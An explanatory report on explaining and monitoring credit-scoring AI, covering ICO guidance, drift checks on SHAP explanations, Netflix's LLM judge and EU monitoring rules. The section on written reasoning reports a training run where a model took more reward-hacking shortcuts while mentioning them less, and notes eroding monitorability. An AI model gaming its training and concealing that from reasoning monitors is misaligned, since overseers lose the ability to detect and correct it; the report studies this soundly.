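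The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five factors to consider: the domain, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. The two lenders might choose as follows.

| Factor | Bank | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Credit, where discrimination is a concern: add fairness | The same |
| Impact | Refusal of a large loan: explain the reasons thoroughly | Approval of an expensive loan: add impact |
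| Data | Facts about people's lives, which they may dispute: add data | The same, but from two companies |
| Urgency | Days or weeks: no change | The customer needs the money today: add safety and performance |
| Audience | The general public: plain language | The same |

Both lenders need rationale, responsibility, fairness and data explanations. The small firm needs two more types because its customers borrow in a hurry and at a high price. It should tell them before they sign what a late payment costs and how often people with a similar score fall behind on repayments.

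The procedure misses some differences. The five factors describe the decision and the person it affects, which are much alike at the two lenders. The lenders differ most in who can supply the answers, and this only becomes clear when each tries to write the explanations.

| Type | What the bank can write | What the small firm has to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The postcode raised the risk from 8 to 19 percent | The supplier's real reasons, to which it adds its own limit |
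| Responsibility | The name of the team that can reverse the decision | Someone at the supplier who can correct the score |
| Data | The forty facts in its file | The records that the supplier added |
| Fairness | Its validators' comparison of refusals across groups | Test results for borrowers like its own |

The ICO concedes that choosing what to prioritise is "not an exact science". It also expects people to want the reasons for a mortgage decision in a form that matches established lending standards. A bank could take this as encouragement to give conventional reasons when the actual reason was the applicant's postcode.

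The guidance may soon change. The ICO is reviewing it because of a 2025 data law, and by February 2026 was working on a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions warns against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", the legal blog Inside Privacy reports.

Another approach starts from readers' questions. In 2020, Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller published a bank of such questions, drawn from earlier research and interviews with 20 designers at IBM. The questions are grouped under headings such as why, why not, what if and how to get a different result. A design team asks future readers which of these questions they would have, ranks those questions by importance and looks for an explanation method that can answer each one.

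This suits front-line staff, whom the ICO's procedure covers in less detail because it is written mainly for the people affected. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents IBM's explanation software, gives a credit example with three kinds of reader. One of them, the loan officer, wants to know why the model recommends approving or refusing someone, and how similar people fared. To answer the second question, the software shows earlier borrowers who resemble the applicant. The bank can find such borrowers in its own records, but the small firm's closest matches are probably other lenders' customers, whose files it has no right to see. The firm can still put questions it can't answer itself to the supplier before signing the contract.

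ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, links different stakeholders' explainability objectives to methods that might meet them, from a system's design to its retirement. The bank could use it to check that its plans cover everyone from developers to customers. The small firm would probably use it mainly as a shared vocabulary for a contract. The specification offers guidance but sets no minimum level of faithfulness, so a supplier could follow it and still give false reasons.

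### What to standardise

The small firm would gain most from a common standard for measuring explanations. It can't negotiate with its supplier or test the score properly, and without such a standard it can't compare suppliers either. The blog post *What explainable AI is, why it matters* lists the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's main obstacles, because it leaves people unable to tell which explanation is true or most useful.

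A standard could also cost less if it applied to the supplier of a model rather than to each firm that uses it. Suppose that documenting and testing a model's explanations costs €50,000 a year. A bank with 100,000 applications a year would pay 50 cents per application, while a firm with 1,000 would pay €50, a sixth of what it earns on a good loan. If the supplier did the work once for 200 such firms, each would pay €250 a year, or 25 cents per application.

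A single template for the explanations themselves is harder to defend. The bank's validator and the small firm's customer could hardly use the same explanation. In a panel discussion reposted as Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability*, David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank stressed the need to specify what to explain, to whom and for what purpose. A fixed form also makes it easier for companies to stop thinking once they have filled it in, as some of those in Bhatt's interviews apparently did.

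Economists have questioned uniform rules on other grounds. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) used a game-theoretic model of two competing firms to challenge the common belief that legally requiring full transparency benefits society. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) studied a lender and an overseer with conflicting aims. Both did better with complex models and explanation tools aimed at the overseer's specific concern than under a rule that allowed only simple, fully transparent models. This is a good argument for letting the bank keep its trees if its validators can examine how they use postcodes. The argument is harder to apply to the small firm, where nobody has the explanation tools or the access needed to use them.

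Both sides of this dispute can be right, because evidence can be standardised without standardising how it is presented. The panel discussion recommends keeping detailed audit and change logs, and comparing how often people reject a system's output in practice with how often they did in tests. Records like these could be much the same everywhere. A supplier could be required to give every buyer the model's version number, all the data behind each score, test results for the buyer's own kind of customer, and a way to rerun an old decision with one fact changed. The bank's developers could be required to give their validators the same. Each lender could then write its own screens and letters, and someone outside the lender could check them against the records.

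## Why the explanation component needs monitoring after deployment

Suppose the bank's explanations have passed a deletion test, and a study found that its loan officers catch more faulty recommendations when they see the explanations. That evidence comes from one version of the model, one set of applicants and one group of officers, and it may no longer apply as these change. The explanation component, the part of the system that produces the explanations, also has its own code, settings and reference data, so it can start giving wrong reasons even when the model's decisions are as good as before.

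A bank that tracks only its model's accuracy wouldn't notice a problem with the explanations, because accuracy depends on decisions and outcomes, not on the reasons given for them. Accuracy is also slow to measure in lending, since a borrower may take a year or more to default, whereas the bank can examine explanations the day they are produced.

### How a tested explanation goes wrong

Explanations may become less faithful overall because the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the explanations are faithful in 90 percent of cases for salaried applicants and 60 percent for the self-employed. When one applicant in ten is self-employed, 87 percent of all explanations are faithful. If the bank starts advertising to freelancers and the self-employed share rises to four in ten, the figure falls to 78 percent, even though the bank has not changed the model or the explanation software.

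Retraining the model causes a different problem. The bank's engineers might install a new model in April and leave the explanation component connected to the March version. Officers would then read accurate explanations of a model the bank no longer uses. The engineers can catch this error by checking that the SHAP scores plus the average output equal the live model's output. If they add up to 16 percent and the live model gives 19, the explanation doesn't match the live model. Even with the right model connected, the old test results don't apply, because the new model may rely on rent where the old one relied on income.

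The component's reference data can also become outdated. Suppose an applicant scores 0.7 and the average score in SHAP's background data is 0.5, so the feature scores add up to +0.2. A year later, the unchanged model still gives the same file 0.7, but people now apply with more debt and the average score has risen to 0.6. The feature scores would add up to only +0.1 if measured against current applicants.

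| | Last year's background data | This year's background data |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Debt | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Postcode | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Income | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Applicant's score | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both columns are correct for their own baseline. If the bank never updates the background data, officers will keep comparing applicants with an outdated average. If it does update the data, the main reason in the refusal letter changes from debt to postcode, even though the applicant and the model are the same. The adding-up check passes in both cases. The bank will have to update the data eventually, but it should choose the date and keep the old version. Otherwise nobody will be able to explain why two similar applicants got different letters.

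Officers' habits also change. In the first weeks they may open every explanation and compare it with the bank statements, but after 300 sensible explanations in a row, many will probably read only the first line. Explanations can then stop helping officers even if they remain faithful, and the bank's study would have missed this because it measured what officers did when the screens were new.

### Monitoring step by step

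The bank could monitor its explanations as follows.

1. It records every explanation as the officer saw it, with the version of the model, the explanation software, the settings and the background data. It also records whether the officer opened it.
2. Each month it compares the distribution of feature scores with a baseline, such as the three months after the officers' study.
3. It re-tests faithfulness by repeating the deletion test on a fixed set of, say, 500 old applications, every month and after every change.
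4. It goes on planting known errors in some files, as in the officers' study, and counts how many the officers catch.
5. It decides in advance which results will trigger which action.

The fixed set is especially useful for finding the cause of a change. The files are always the same, so if the results differ from last month's, something in the system must be different. (With LIME, the bank would have to fix the random draws too.)

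| What has changed since the baseline | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Feature scores for new applicants, but nothing on the fixed set | Different applicants |
| The model's outputs on the fixed set | A new or retrained model |
| Feature scores on the fixed set, but not the outputs | New software, settings or background data |
| Only the share of planted errors that officers catch | Officers' habits |

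The fixed set won't reveal that the background data is outdated, because the old files still match the old background. To detect this, the bank has to compare the average output in the background data with the average among recent applicants (0.5 and 0.6 in the example). The fixed set also contains few of the new freelancers, so the bank needs a second set of recent files.

Planting errors is the only one of these checks that shows whether explanations still help people, but the results are noisy. If officers normally catch 60 percent of planted errors and the bank plants 50 a quarter, the quarterly catch rate can range from about 46 to 74 percent by chance alone. With 200 errors over a year, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 percent. A bank could therefore need most of a year to notice a moderate decline. It must also use copies of closed applications, so that no real applicant gets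 a decision based on a planted error.

### A drift figure and its false alarms

To compare distributions, the bank can count how often each feature is the top reason for a refusal. Suppose debt came first in 50 percent of refusals in the baseline period, income in 30 percent and postcode in 20 percent. Six months later, the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. A simple measure of drift is half the sum of the absolute changes:

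$$D=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|=\tfrac12\,(0.2+0+0.2)=0.2$$

where *p*ᵢ is a feature's old share and *q*ᵢ its new one. It is as if a fifth of all refusals had switched from debt to postcode as the top reason.

The model's accuracy may not have changed, and a bank that monitored only accuracy would then miss that postcode had become its most common reason for refusing people. A drift of 0.2 doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the explanations, because they may correctly reflect a real change, such as the bank starting to lend in districts with many defaults. Explanations can also be wrong when there is no drift, since wrongly giving debt as the reason every month produces a stable distribution.

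The rate of false alarms depends mostly on the number of cases. If nothing had changed, a small lender with 50 refusals a month would still see *D* exceed 0.05 in roughly two months out of three, and reach 0.2 in about one month in a hundred. At a bank with 5,000 refusals a month, *D* would almost never exceed 0.05 by chance.

Large lenders have the opposite problem. With 5,000 refusals, a rise in debt's share from 50 to 52 percent is statistically significant but rarely needs action. The bank's threshold should therefore take into account the size of a change as well as its statistical significance. Testing many features separately also produces more false alarms. If the bank tests all forty features each month and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, it should expect two false alarms a month. Staff who have investigated twenty false alarms will be slow to look into the next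 alarm, for the same reason that officers stop reading explanations.

The bank can reduce false alarms by using one overall figure, waiting for a second month before it reacts to moderate drift, and checking the fixed set before it changes anything. Its rules might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Measure | Investigate | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and average don't add up to the live output | – | In any case at all: hide the explanations until engineers fix them |
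| Drift in the top reason | 0.1 in two successive months | 0.2, if the fixed set shows a fault: restore the previous version |
| Faithful explanations on the fixed set | Below 85% | Below 80%: warn officers and recheck recent refusal letters |
| Planted errors caught over a year | Below 53% | Below 45%: have a second officer review refusals |

Applicants keep receiving wrong reasons during a waiting period, so the adding-up check doesn't have one. When the software computes the scores exactly, a mismatch beyond rounding can't be due to chance.

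### Using explanations to study the change itself

In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) points out that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data. When the data changes, their explanations can become outdated, inconsistent over time and misleading. A common way to adapt these methods is to rerun them at intervals, as the bank does with its monthly comparison. Stefanowski considers this limited because a series of snapshots doesn't explain how or why the system's behaviour changed.

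Stefanowski's group has tried two alternatives. One uses prototypes, typical cases that represent the predictions of a collection of decision trees. The researchers compare the prototypes before and after a change, measuring how far they moved and how much the assignment of cases to them differs. In experiments on artificial and real data, these measures helped detect drift, and plots of the prototypes' features helped trace its causes.

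The other alternative uses group counterfactuals, which give one recommended change to a whole group of similar people. Suppose a group of refused applicants needs 0.6 units more income and 0.2 more time in the job, with each feature scaled by how much it usually varies. After a change in the data, the same group needs 0.2 more income and 0.6 more time in the job. The researchers compare the two sets of numbers by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

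$$\frac{0.6\times0.2+0.2\times0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2+0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.2^2+0.6^2}}=\frac{0.24}{0.40}=0.6$$

A low value suggests that the line between approval and refusal has moved near this group. It also shows where the drift happened, because other groups may still have a similarity close to 1. But the cosine doesn't measure the vector's length, so a lender should track that too. If the group now needed 1.2 units of income and 0.4 of time in the job, the similarity would still be 1, although everyone in it would have to improve twice as much to get a loan.

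Stefanowski sensibly recommends analysing changes in the data, the model's performance and the explanations together, since none of the three is enough on its own to identify a cause. But the paper gives no detection rates, so a lender can't tell how many changes these methods would miss or how many false alarms they would raise. Stefanowski also says that existing measures of explanation quality describe single points in time, and that evaluating explanations as they change remains one of the field's hardest problems.

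### A system that checks every explanation

Netflix has gone further than sampling by checking each explanation before members see it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and experiments with it on the company's mobile app. One language model writes a sentence that recommends a title by comparing it with something the member has watched. A second model, called the judge, passes or fails the sentence on three essential criteria and gives a reason. If the sentence fails, the first model receives the reason and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, Netflix shows no explanation.

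The system assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week at a cost of a few thousand US dollars, and more than 75 percent passed within three retries. Better judging couldn't make up for a poor writer. In a test with 1,000 explanations and four writers, the weakest writer's pass rate stayed below 50 percent even after 12 retries. Kong and colleagues therefore treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the writer, not the judge, has got worse.

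The judge needs checking as well. Netflix started with about 900 explanations that people had labelled, slightly more than half of them failures, and adjusted the judge's instructions to bring its verdicts closer to the labels. In choosing between versions of the judge, Netflix gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones. It also scored each version on whether it failed explanations for the right reason, because the writer acts on that reason.

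After launch, at least three people rated a sample of about 300 explanations each week, with extra weight on new titles. The sample included explanations that the judge had rejected. Kong and colleagues took the majority view as correct and scored both the judge and the individual raters against it. The judge triggers an alert if its score falls below

$$\text{raters' average}-2\times\text{raters' standard deviation}$$

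If the three raters catch 92, 90 and 88 percent of the bad explanations, their average is 90 and the standard deviation is 2, so the judge has to catch 86 percent. If they catch 95, 85 and 75 percent, the average is 85 and the standard deviation is 10, so the judge has to catch only 65 percent. The moving threshold avoids false alarms in weeks when the cases are hard for everyone. However, it also drops when raters become careless, and three people give only a rough estimate of how much raters differ.

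In the five weeks of the main experiment, the judge never triggered an alert, so nobody yet knows how well the alarm and the planned retuning work in practice. In the weekly reviews, however, people noticed problems that the agreement figures didn't show, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Some explanations met every essential criterion but were still confusing. When a problem recurred, the company's writers revised the guidelines for the raters and the judge. The lender's monthly figures probably wouldn't show similar problems, so someone should also read a few dozen explanations.

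Netflix also compared members who saw explanations with members who didn't, in a test covering tens of millions of people. The explanations increased viewing of titles members hadn't watched before by 0.2 percent, and sessions in which members found something to play by 0.3 percent. These results show that the explanations influence people slightly, but not that the explanations are faithful. Kong and colleagues keep the three criteria confidential. The system also writes each explanation for a title before choosing which members will see it, so the text can hardly explain why the algorithm recommended the title to a particular member.

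A bank could use the same arrangement for refusal letters, with a judge that compares each letter with the feature scores and the results of rerunning the model. The bank couldn't drop the letters that failed, because a refused applicant is entitled to reasons. If a quarter of 1,000 letters failed, a person would have to write those 250.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Training can change what a language model mentions in its written reasoning, even though that reasoning has no background data to go out of date. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high training score without doing the task as intended.

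*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a run in which signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, while language about shortcuts became 61 percent rarer. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

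If those signs reflect actual shortcuts well, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would have been 126 by the end, and unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a clear improvement. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in products.

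The lender could make this mistake on purpose if it found the postcode in its language model's reasoning and trained the model to stop mentioning it. The reasoning on the officers' screens would look better, but the model might go on using the postcode. The lender should instead measure the postcode's effect by changing it and rerunning the model, and leave the reasoning out of the training target. It can also repeat the hint test on each new version, with the same planted notes in the same files. If fewer of the notes are acknowledged in the reasoning, that is a warning even if the recommendations are as accurate as before.

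The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers a broader version of this problem. It defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers now commonly have one language model review another's actions, reasoning or both, and block an action before it does harm.

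In May 2026 the institute warned that the foundations of this kind of oversight were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. The evidence comes from pre-release tests of the most advanced models, which mostly work as agents on long tasks, so it doesn't show that the reasoning in a loan recommendation has become less informative. But a lender that moves to a newer model can't assume that the new model's reasoning is at least as informative as the old one's.

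### What the rules require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, in the chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and the data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risks, and providers need a written plan for it.

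The article covers explanations indirectly, without mentioning them, because the requirements a provider must keep checking include Article 13, on interpretable output, and Article 14, on human oversight. If the component deteriorated so far that officers could no longer interpret the scores correctly, the system would presumably no longer comply, and the provider's monitoring ought to detect this. However, the provider doesn't have to measure faithfulness specifically, and a provider that tracked only accuracy could easily believe it had done enough.

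The European Commission could fill this gap in its guidance on monitoring plans, which must include a template. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template by February 2026. The guidance is now due by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements begin to apply to credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that providers' monitoring duties became applicable on 2 August 2026. But under the amendment that the European Union adopted in July, the requirements they are supposed to check compliance with apply to these products only from August 2028.

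The duty falls on the provider, which matters most to the small firm that buys its scores. The provider can monitor the component's output, but only the firm can see whether its staff still read the explanations. The article allows providers to use data from deployers, so the contract could require the firm to report how often staff open explanations and which errors they find. The bank built its own model, so it would have to do all the monitoring itself. It may include the Act's elements in the monitoring that financial rules already require, as long as the protection is equivalent.

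Medical-device rules are similar. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration can approve planned changes to a device's AI model in advance, along with the manufacturer's methods for testing them. A heat map on a scan is part of what the device shows the radiologist, so a misleading one could count as a fault. But neither set of rules requires a separate, recurring test of whether the map still reflects the model. A manufacturer could retrain the model and show that it finds as many bleeds as before, but not test the maps.

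Bank supervisors also expect lenders to monitor their models, and Canada's Guideline E-23 will cover those models until they are retired. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk call for regular monitoring of performance against set thresholds. They mention explainability as a factor a bank may consider when judging a model's complexity, but they don't call for repeated tests of the explanations.

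A bank could close most of the gap without waiting for a new rule. The UK principles define a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into output. Software that computes SHAP scores from a file and a set of background data fits that description. If the bank lists its explanation component as a separate model, the component gets an owner, an independent validation and its own thresholds, and someone has to approve each change to the background data.
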